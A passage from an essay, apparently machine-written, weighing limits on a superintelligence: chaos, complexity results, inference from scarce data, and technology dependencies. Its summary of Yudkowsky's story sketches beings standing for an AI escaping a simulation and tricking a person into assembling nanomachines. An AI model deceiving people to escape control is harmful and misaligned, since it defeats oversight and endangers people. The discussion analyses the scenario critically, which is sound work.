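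Another way is to correct errors as they appear. A person balancing a broom on her palm can't predict which way it will be leaning a minute from now, but she can keep it upright until her arm tires. Each time she looks at the broom, her error about its position shrinks back to δ, and by the formula for the forecast horizon, it takes another (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) to grow to Δ. She therefore has to make each correction within one horizon of the last, but the task as a whole can last much longer. If errors doubled every two days and she could tolerate an error a thousand times her measurement error, she would need to make a correction about every twenty days.

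Control of this kind requires the controller to observe the system before the deadline, know roughly what an action will do in the short term, and be able to push hard enough to undo the error. The broom meets all three conditions. The weather mostly fails the third, because people can observe a storm in detail but have nothing strong enough to push it off course. A drug that causes harm only after twenty years of use fails the first, because doctors notice the problem too late to protect the patients who have been taking it.

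One reader suggested that chaos might even help an AI, because a tiny push could redirect a system in which tiny differences grow. This is true in principle, but the AI would have to know how each possible push would grow, which takes the same precise knowledge as a long forecast. Other readers pointed out that the system would drift away again once the AI stopped intervening. A much less intelligent opponent could also cancel the AI's pushes by observing and correcting the system more often. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to plans that depend on a long chain of events nobody can observe or correct, but it matters much less to projects that people or machines can adjust as they go.

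### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Many problems can be solved by a known method that would take too long to carry out. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is much faster than trying every group. A fast method for this problem, or for any of the tens of thousands equivalent to it, would give a fast method for all of them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If P ≠ NP, there is no fast method for the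 Facebook problem.

When the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every answer, better hardware hardly helps. A puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible answers. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer had been running at the limit of physics since the Big Bang, trying one answer per operation, it would only just have finished a puzzle with 227 choices, and a computer twice as fast would have finished one with 228.

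In practice, programs routinely solve puzzles with many thousands of choices, because most real problems have some structure that a good method can exploit. Walsh and Genewein et al. concede that many complexity limits apply only to the worst case. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that we would still need P = NP to tackle.

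Walsh maintains that even approximate methods have limits, and a result from October 2026 supports him. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems, doing slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as the Facebook problem. But this is a limit only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

People usually believe a conjectured limit because human experts have looked for a faster method and failed, so it is weaker evidence about what no mind can do than a proven limit is. In late 2026, AI systems settled several of these conjectures, proving some and disproving others.

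| Conjectured limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A matrix's permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications (VP ≠ VNP) | Proved |
| Checking whether three of *n* numbers add up to zero takes about *n*² steps (3SUM) | Refuted; *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps (all-pairs shortest paths) | Refuted; *n*^2.9995 is enough |
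| Solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables (Exponential Time Hypothesis) | Refuted |
| No fast method exists for the Facebook problem and its equivalents (P ≠ NP) | Open |

VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of turning an *n* × *n* grid of numbers into a single number. To get the permanent, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which allows enough cancellation for a computer to find it quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no similarly fast method, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that he was right. Any method that computes the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(*c*(log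 *n*)^(4/3)) steps for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

This limit holds for every mind, including the AI systems that proved it. But it covers only methods made up of additions and multiplications. No one has ruled out a fast method that works directly on the binary digits of the entries.

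The 3SUM and shortest-paths conjectures had seemed safe because nobody had improved the exponents in the textbook methods after decades of trying. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered and that they simplified and strengthened. It computes only a chosen few entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Over the years, researchers had also found many ways to convert one of these problems into another, and had taken these links as a sign that all the problems were hard. The same conversions now extend the speed-up from one problem to the rest.

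The gains are tiny. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% below *n*², before counting any extra overhead in the new method. To halve the work, the input would have to contain about 2^1250 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis failed by a similarly small margin. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both found methods for which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and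 calculated that, for counting the solutions to lists with as many conditions as variables, it would overtake the best earlier methods only at about 2^420 conditions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible, and that many results based on the stronger one still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

So far, the refuted limits have been wrong as absolute claims but close to right in practice. Later discoveries could show that they were further off. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices is roughly *n* to some power, and the best known power fell from about 2.37 in August 2026 to 2.25 in October. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved 2.25 optimal for methods that use only arithmetic. Gasarch, the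 post's author, had expected either a further improvement or a long period without news, and had never considered that anyone might prove a limit.

P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, although a well-supported one. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle the question soon, while Aaronson says he has no idea when a proof might come.

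### What the limits mean for ageing

Physical and mathematical limits can rule out a goal that conflicts with them. No mind on Earth could send a question to a star ten light years away and have the answer within fifteen years. Such a conflict is much harder to find for the goal of treating ageing. Repairing a body doesn't require faster-than-light signals or a solution to the halting problem. Finding the best possible combination of drugs might take an impractical amount of computation, but patients would be happy with one that was good enough. Chaos in the body could make a patient's health hard to forecast years ahead, but doctors can examine the patient and change the treatment.

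The list of limits therefore leaves open whether ageing can be cured, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The limits most likely to delay a cure are the ones without a formula: living things age in real time, and medicines and equipment take time to make.

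## How much can be inferred from very little data?

Nobody can learn more from an observation than the information in it allows, but people often learn much less. A superintelligence could therefore learn more from the same evidence than any scientist has. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which combines a short story with an argument, makes the best-known claim about how much more.

In the story, humans stand for an AI, and the senders of a message stand for us. The humans live in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a message in bits. It stops after a month and a half, and the roughly 4.2 million bits form a grid. Scientists study the grid for ten years, and two main theories survive. One treats it as a picture of objects in five dimensions, and the other as a pattern that develops from cell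 to cell by simple rules. Then a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the first theory but not the leading versions of the second. Over many more grids, the humans work out the physics of the senders' world and realise that their own universe is a simulation on a computer there. The senders think very slowly, so the humans have half a billion years to plan while three days pass outside. They get access to the senders' internet and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines.

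Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. In it, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. He adds that the superintelligence might still rank Newton's theory higher, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

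The story can't show that this is true, because its author chose what the message would reveal. Part of the plot even suggests the opposite. A civilisation full of Einsteins failed to choose between two theories in ten years of thinking, then managed it with about two minutes of new data. One reader also objected that these people could decode the message only because they had grown up in a rich world of their own.

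### Considering a theory and having reason to believe it

Yudkowsky's claim could mean that the machine would think of general relativity, or that it would have good grounds to believe the theory. Thinking of a theory requires no evidence. A program that printed every possible string of symbols would eventually print Einstein's equations, along with an enormous number of false ones. To have good grounds to believe general relativity, the machine would need evidence that favours the theory over its rivals.

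Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for weighing evidence, shows how this works. To compare theories A and B, you start with the odds you gave them beforehand and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each theory made the observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true).

Suppose a machine initially considers Newton's theory ten times as probable as Einstein's, and then watches an apple fall one metre. The two theories' predictions differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre. Each frame is therefore as probable under one theory as under the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for all practical purposes and the odds stay at 10 to 1. Another thousand frames wouldn't change the odds, and a faster computer would only calculate the same ratio sooner.

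Einstein's theory predicts that the Sun bends light passing its edge by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). As Strevens explains in *The Knowledge Machine*, this is twice the Newtonian figure, and it was the reason for Arthur Eddington's expedition to observe the solar eclipse of 1919. If astronomers measured exactly 1.75 arcseconds, with a standard error of 0.3, Newton's value would be about 2.92 standard errors away. If the errors followed a bell curve, the likelihood ratio would be e^(2.92²/2), or about 70, in Einstein's favour. This one measurement would turn odds of 10 to 1 against Einstein into 7 to 1 for him.

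In the apple's case, the evidence fits more than one theory, which philosophers call underdetermination. A mind can then look for evidence that distinguishes between the theories, or prefer one for another reason, such as simplicity. Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on simplicity.

### The best possible learner

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, expresses the preference for simplicity mathematically. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (With a suitable encoding, the weights add up to at most 1.) As each new bit of data arrives, the method discards the programs that predicted it incorrectly and uses the rest to predict the next one. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence score, learns this way.

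Genewein and colleagues note that, on average over all computable worlds, no method makes fewer mistakes than the ideal learner. Suppose a program of *n* bits produces the data. Its predictions are always right, so it keeps its weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong bit, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight are ruled out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so more than *n* mistakes would bring it below the weight of the correct program, which is impossible. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however long the data continues.

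A small webcam picture, 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits, so Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limit is far above anything people achieve. But the guarantee covers only predictions. If two programs always predict the same frames, the method never discards either, and the ratio of their weights never changes. AIXI could forecast every frame of the apple's fall without determining whether Newton or Einstein was right.

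Its preference between them would depend on the lengths of the programs, which depend partly on the programming language. Einstein's equations are short in a language designed for curved geometry and much longer in one that has to define the geometry first. A program can translate between any two languages, so the difference has a fixed size. It matters less as data accumulates, but it could matter a great deal with only three frames.

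Yudkowsky acknowledges such limits, writing that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with some fact provides no information about it. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), he calculates that picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A webcam supplies far more bits than that, but most of them describe things like the colour of the apple's skin, which is little help in choosing a law of gravity.

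Efficient learners need fewer observations. In an example based on one reader's comment, a learner that eliminates half of the remaining theories with each observation needs 30 observations to get from a billion theories to one. A learner that eliminates only a quarter needs about 72. Neither makes any progress with observations that eliminate nothing. In that situation AIXI would explore, because it takes exploratory actions when it expects the knowledge to be useful later. A machine that can only look through a webcam can't take such actions.

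### Two apples on a webcam

The most detailed reply to Yudkowsky came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would believe the equations, though he recognises that Yudkowsky may have meant only that it would invent them. He also accepts that a few frames could reveal a lot. Two pictures of an apple that turns slightly between them might be enough to infer that objects are solid and three-dimensional, and a third would make it possible to measure acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 5 millimetres between the first two frames and 16 between the next two. A fourth frame would test whether the acceleration is constant, and each frame after that would add less and less.

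A constant acceleration is still a long way from Newton's law, in which all masses attract one another. If the law is true, two apples should attract each other too. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, but the correct one supports his point just as well. During a half-second fall, each apple would move about 3 × 10⁻¹² metres towards the other, which is much less than the width of an atom. By his estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, or about seven billion times as hard.

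Averaging many videos would reduce random errors, but only with the square root of the number of measurements. If each video located the apples to within a tenth of a millimetre, the machine would need about 10¹⁵ videos to make the error as small as the effect. That estimate holds only if the errors are random. As titotal points out, two apples side by side might change the flow of air in a way that pushes them together slightly, and averaging would not remove that error.

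A video of two apples falling side by side without approaching each other would even look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. To explain their fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lay out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

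The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky more than titotal allows. Einstein began developing general relativity from the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A brilliant mind watching an apple might have the same idea and then add curved spacetime to its list of possibilities. titotal's calculation doesn't refute this weaker reading of the claim, but it is a good refutation of the stronger one, that the mind could identify the correct law. The stronger reading matters more for what a superintelligence could do, because an engineer can't design much with a law that is only one of many possibilities.

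### Evidence that needed instruments

In 1798, Henry Cavendish detected the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, using equipment made for the purpose. He hung a rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kilograms near each of the small ones. The Earth pulls straight down, so it couldn't turn the rod. The large balls pulled the small ones sideways, twisting the wire until its stiffness balanced the attraction. Cavendish moved the large balls to the opposite sides, which reversed the twist and let him separate their effect from any constant disturbance. A wooden case kept out draughts, and he took his readings through telescopes from outside the room.

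The force on each small ball was roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons, which is over 50,000 times the force between titotal's apples but only about the weight of a grain of fine sand. As titotal says, nobody would have measured such a force by accident. A cleverer person watching ordinary objects couldn't have measured it either.

Mercury was a similar case on a larger scale. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves round. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, explain that the pull of the other planets accounted for more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century, but observations showed 45 more, give or take 5. General relativity predicts an excess of 43. That is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, so astronomers needed good telescopes and a very long series of records to notice it.

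Even then, the anomaly didn't settle the question by itself. Newton's theory could also explain it if there was unseen matter near the Sun, and astronomers searched for decades, without success, for a planet they had already named Vulcan.

### What Einstein had to go on

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but for more than fifty years nobody had the theory needed to explain it. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein found that theory with almost no new data about gravity, by working out what the other laws of physics had in common and asking what a law of gravity would look like if it followed the same pattern.

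Some of the clues were contradictions between existing theories. Newton's formula for gravity doesn't include time, so if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, requires a delay of at least eight minutes, the time light takes to arrive. Anyone who knew both theories could find this conflict without new observations. Einstein first tried to resolve it in 1907 and finished in 1915.

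The history of general relativity is messier than Yudkowsky suggests. He writes that Einstein made no mistake along the way that needed further experimental evidence to correct, and that as far as he knows Einstein used Mercury only at the end. But according to Janssen and Renn, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso applied a draft of the theory to Mercury's orbit in 1913. They first got about 1,800 arcseconds per century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. The correct answer for the draft was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about this and carried on with the draft, but in November 1915 he gave the 18 as one of his reasons for abandoning it.

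Observation therefore mattered more than Yudkowsky thought, although it didn't give Einstein the theory. In 1952 Einstein wrote that his equations would be convincing even without Mercury or the other classic tests. But his data was scarce only on the points where his theory differed from Newton's. Much of what he relied on, such as the laws of electromagnetism, came from generations of careful experiments, and three frames of an apple contain none of those results.

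Einstein's example is also subject to a selection effect, since we remember him because he was right. A reader of *Einstein's Arrogance* objected that most theorists are convinced of their theories and wrong, so Einstein may have been one lucky theorist among many. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning but doubts that luck could explain repeated success. That is reasonable, but we still don't know how often even an excellent theorist could get so far without a test.

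### An AI that has read the literature

titotal concedes that no real AI would be as restricted as the one with the webcam, and he expects that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information. An AI trained on human writing, which includes the results of past experiments, might need fewer new observations than AIXI would if AIXI started from nothing. AIXI is best only on average, so a learner whose starting assumptions suit our world can beat it here. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison for a trained model is AIXI with the same training data.

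Existing knowledge contains conclusions that nobody has drawn. In a research roundup, Anthropic (2026) describes how an AI simplified and generalised a particle physics formula that people had derived. Physicists have since applied the same approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The AI needed no new measurements because it was working out the consequences of accepted theory. Finding a new theory is harder. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for this ability by training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity.

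People have begun to build models of this kind. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on old text totalling 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on such attempts, describes another model, trained only on texts written before 1900. When its developer described experiments in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its attempts failed, and it often seemed to imitate the style of old physics books.

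These failures are weak evidence about superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention modern text collections of three trillion tokens, more than fifty times what Luo and colleagues had, so the historical models are poor substitutes for the best current systems. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues more generally that the structure of language models makes them incapable of getting from experience to new basic principles, but that is hard to establish from the failures of today's models. Zhang also reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan saw real conceptual progress in an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, although the AI had combined ideas already in the literature.

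Mullainathan's own experiment supports part of Yudkowsky's case. He and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, but the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. A single law explained all the orbits, so a better learner could have found it in the same data.

General relativity and quantum theory conflict, and physicists have several proposals for a theory to replace both. Choosing among these is harder than choosing between Newton and Einstein, because they differ most clearly at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest collider can reach. A superintelligence that had read all of physics might find that only one is consistent with everything already known, much as Einstein found a conflict that others had overlooked. If several were consistent, it would need a measurement that no existing instrument can make.

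## Why does technology depend on earlier technology?

Someone has to build an instrument before anyone can measure with it, and it may need parts and materials that don't exist yet either. The tech tree argument turns this point into a general reply to the omnipotence assumption:

1. Every technology has prerequisites, which must exist before anyone can make it.
2. Those prerequisites have prerequisites of their own, so a very advanced technology lies at the end of a long chain.
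3. Each link in the chain takes time that thinking can't remove.
4. Even a superintelligence would therefore need a long time to get from today's technology to a very advanced one.

Hardly anyone disputes that technology depends on earlier technology. How much this would limit a superintelligence depends on how many technologies must be developed in sequence, and on how much time better thinking could save at each step. The history of technology provides much less clear evidence on those two questions.

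### Which arrows count

A tech tree is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following its arrows never leads back to the start. Some real dependencies look like loops. For example, iron foundries made parts for steam engines, and steam engines then powered the foundries' bellows. The loop disappears once the graph separates earlier versions of a technology from later ones, because the first engines used iron from foundries that ran on water power.

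The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has drawn a graph like this for the whole history of technology, which he describes in Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. It has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. That is about 1.1 connections per technology, far too few to list everything each one needs. Many of the connections also record influence rather than need. For example, one line runs from Samuel Colt's revolver, through an astronomer's rotating camera, to Thomas Edison's film camera of 1891. The revolver gave someone an idea, but making a film camera doesn't require a revolver. Weather forecasting, by contrast, does require something like the telegraph, because a storm can outrun a messenger on a horse.

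A superintelligence might have thought of the film camera without the revolver, so it needn't be slowed down by the lack of an earlier technology that only inspired a later one. The tech tree argument needs stricter dependencies. One test for them is whether someone who already had the idea for the later technology would still be unable to build it without the earlier one. Four kinds of prerequisite pass this test.

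| Kind of prerequisite | James Watt's steam engine | A modern computer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How much heat steam gives up when it condenses | How a few foreign atoms change the way silicon conducts |
| Instruments | A machine that bores a straight, round cylinder | A machine that prints patterns much finer than a virus |
| Materials | Sound iron castings | Silicon with almost no impurities |
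| Supporting industries | Foundries, coal mines and skilled fitters | Makers of mirrors, lasers and very pure chemicals |

Thinking can supply missing knowledge directly if the answer is implicit in data people already have, but it can only find better ways to get a missing instrument, material or industry.

Some inventions were also delayed for reasons not listed in the table. Crawford argues in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention must have a market as well as be technically possible. A superintelligence with its own resources might not need customers, so we can learn little about how fast it could work from delays caused by a lack of buyers.

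### Watt's cylinder

Most steam engines in British mines in the 1760s were of a type that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a spray of cold water then condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the air above pushed the piston down. Each spray also cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of fuel.

Watt came across this problem while repairing a model engine for Glasgow College. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes his experiment showing that steam could bring six times its own weight of well water to the boil. His friend Joseph Black, a professor at the college, could explain the result because he had already discovered that steam holds a large amount of hidden heat. On a Sunday walk in 1765, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

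Watt had the idea in an afternoon but needed ten more years to produce a satisfactory engine. Newcomen had sealed the top of his piston with a layer of water, which would have boiled away in Watt's hot cylinder. Watt therefore needed a tight-fitting piston, and no one could bore a cylinder accurately enough. One of his cylinders, 18 inches across, was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other. He tried pistons of leather, cork and asbestos, and sealed them with horse dung, tallow and vegetable oil, but steam still leaked.

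The best boring machine of the time had its cutting head on a bar loosely supported at one end. According to the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, the weight of the head made it cut mostly along the bottom of the cylinder, and it followed any bends in the casting. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who also made cannon, used a rigid bar supported at both ends, so the cutter travelled in a straight line. In 1775 he bored a cylinder for Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, who soon reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* states that the engine's success depended entirely on a steam-tight fit between piston and cylinder.

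The wait for a tool explains only part of the ten years, although the story is often used as an example of an idea that had to wait for one. Watt was often short of money and worked as a canal engineer to pay his bills, and his first major backer went bankrupt in 1773. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* cites the economic historian F. M. Scherer, who thought Watt could probably have made the engine work with Newcomen's type of seal. That engine would have burned more coal than Watt's final version but less than Newcomen's engine.

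Wilkinson's machine didn't depend on any new science or material either. It was a stiff iron bar with a bearing at each end, and a better engineer than Watt might have thought of it in 1765. Someone would still have had to build the machine before boring the cylinder, but most of the delay came from problems that more insight or money could have solved.

The same engineer would have had a much harder time in ancient Rome. Newcomen's engines used so much fuel that they were expensive to run anywhere except at a coal mine, so even perfect drawings would have been of little use without mines and foundries. The historian Bret Devereaux concludes that the Roman Empire was never close to an industrial revolution, because it lacked many of the preconditions (Devereaux 2022, in his essay series *Collections*).

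### From glass tubes to chips

Computer chips depend on a long series of earlier inventions. Asterisk traces electronics back to the Geissler tube, a gas-filled glass curiosity of the 1850s that glowed in attractive colours. It led to the vacuum diode in 1904 and soon afterwards to the triode, in which a small voltage controls a larger current. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur describes how engineers used the triode as a switch, with its two positions standing for 0 and 1. They wired switches into logic circuits, and logic circuits into the first electronic computers, within about four decades.

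Silicon transistors did the same job as vacuum tubes in less space, but they needed purer silicon than anyone had been able to make. An engineer controls how silicon conducts by adding perhaps one atom of phosphorus or boron for every fifty million atoms of silicon. If the silicon contained one stray atom in every million, these would outnumber the added atoms by fifty to one. Laboratories learned to make silicon pure enough, and to grow it in single crystals, in the early 1950s. The first silicon transistors followed in 1954.

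Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Researchers first printed patterns with this kind of light in the mid-1980s, but manufacturers didn't use it for mass production until 2019.

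Someone in 1950 with a complete description of one of these machines couldn't have built it, because they would have needed better lasers, vacuum pumps and mirrors, and computers fast enough to control them all. But engineers could have worked on many of those things at the same time, so the thirty years of development may not all have been necessary. There was also more than one way to make advanced chips. In 2018, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sold chips of its "7-nanometre" generation made without extreme ultraviolet light. It used an older kind of light and printed the finest layers in several passes.

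### Inventions that several people made at once

If technologies become possible only when their prerequisites exist, several people should often invent the same one at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to railways. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Robert Merton concluded slightly more cautiously that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

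For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. It uses a great deal of electricity, and practical generators had been on sale only since the 1870s. Similarly, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, as Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

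Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish civilisation, which had developed separately for over 10,000 years. As a recent example, they estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

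All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and they use the argument to defend doing so. The Cosmos Institute argues in a point-by-point rebuttal that their belief is closer to faith than to law, and that people have steered technology before. The evidence from the Americas is also mixed. The Inca ran an empire of millions without wheeled vehicles or a conventional system of writing. A Spaniard would have considered both to be essential early steps.

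Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out a more basic weakness in lists of simultaneous inventions. They prove that several people can have the same idea, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody compiled them from a complete survey of ideas.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter has since used Claude to estimate more systematically how early a wide range of inventions could have appeared. By his estimates, most arrived fairly soon after they became possible. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine light for its power. Such engines existed by about 1880, so an aeroplane could have flown in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

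Although people were already inventing things almost as soon as they could, a superintelligence might still have saved a lot of time, because short delays add up along a chain of inventions. If each of ten successive inventions came fifteen years after it became possible, as the aeroplane did, the last would arrive 150 years later than necessary. Potter's dates are also based on when the prerequisites appeared in history, and a faster inventor might have had the light engine earlier too.

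### Technologies as combinations

Arthur explains the whole tree with a single mechanism. New technologies are combinations of existing ones, and each can then become a component of others. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) describes how this shortens later steps. Once a manufacturer sells complete electric motors, the inventor of a drill can buy one instead of obtaining magnets, wire and bearings and learning to assemble them.

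Arthur and Polak (2004) tested the idea with logic circuits in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. Their program started with one component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It wired components together at random and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs, from simple logical operations to adding numbers. It could then use these circuits as parts. After about 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. A circuit with that many inputs (16) and outputs (9) can assign outputs to inputs in 2^(9 × 2¹⁶), or about 10^177,554, different ways. The program could never have found the right one by luck, and it reached complicated circuits only by making simpler ones first.

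This shows that blind search needs useful intermediate steps, but not that a designer does. An engineering student who understands binary arithmetic can draw an eight-bit adder on paper, using about seventy NAND gates, without first finding a use for any of the circuits in between. She still needs the gates to build it. The tech tree argument often confuses needing earlier technology as a step toward discovery with needing it as a component. A superintelligence could skip many steps that people took only because they didn't yet know the final design, but it would still need every part that the final machine contains.

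In *An -ology of technology*, a reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology doubted that anyone had ever denied Arthur's main point and asked what the theory could predict. Models of combination do make one general prediction, that invention should speed up. Many use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of new things that could arise next from what exists now. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) uses it to explain why human tools changed very slowly for a long time and then multiplied suddenly.

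A simple version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose there are *M* technologies, and that in each period a given combination of *i* of them yields something new with probability α^*i*, where α is a small number. Adding up all the possible combinations gives an expected number of new technologies equal to

(1 + α)^*M* − 1.

If α is 0.01, ten technologies produce about 0.1 new ones per period, a hundred produce 1.7, and five hundred produce about 144. The model leaves out the time it takes to build and test each invention, so it can't be accurate for the later stages, when it predicts thousands of new technologies at once.

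The fact that new technologies combine earlier ones also supports the view that a superintelligence could achieve a great deal. The 1,550 technologies in Fortier-Dubois's tree form about 1.2 million pairs and 619 million groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless, but nobody has looked at more than a tiny fraction. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that he and Polak used logic circuits because a computer would struggle to judge whether it made sense to combine, for example, papermaking and the Haber process (which makes ammonia for fertiliser). Today's language models can produce a reasonable first assessment of such combinations. A superintelligence could presumably sort through all the pairs and pick out a few worth trying, so it might find valuable inventions only one step away from present technology.

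### The critical path

A small example shows how much the order of the steps matters. Suppose a project requires twenty inventions, each taking two years to build and test. The longest chain, in which each invention depends on the one before, has six steps. A separate chain has five, and all the others are shorter.

An invention can be ready no sooner than its own building time plus the time at which its last prerequisite is ready:

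ready time = own building time + latest ready time among its prerequisites.

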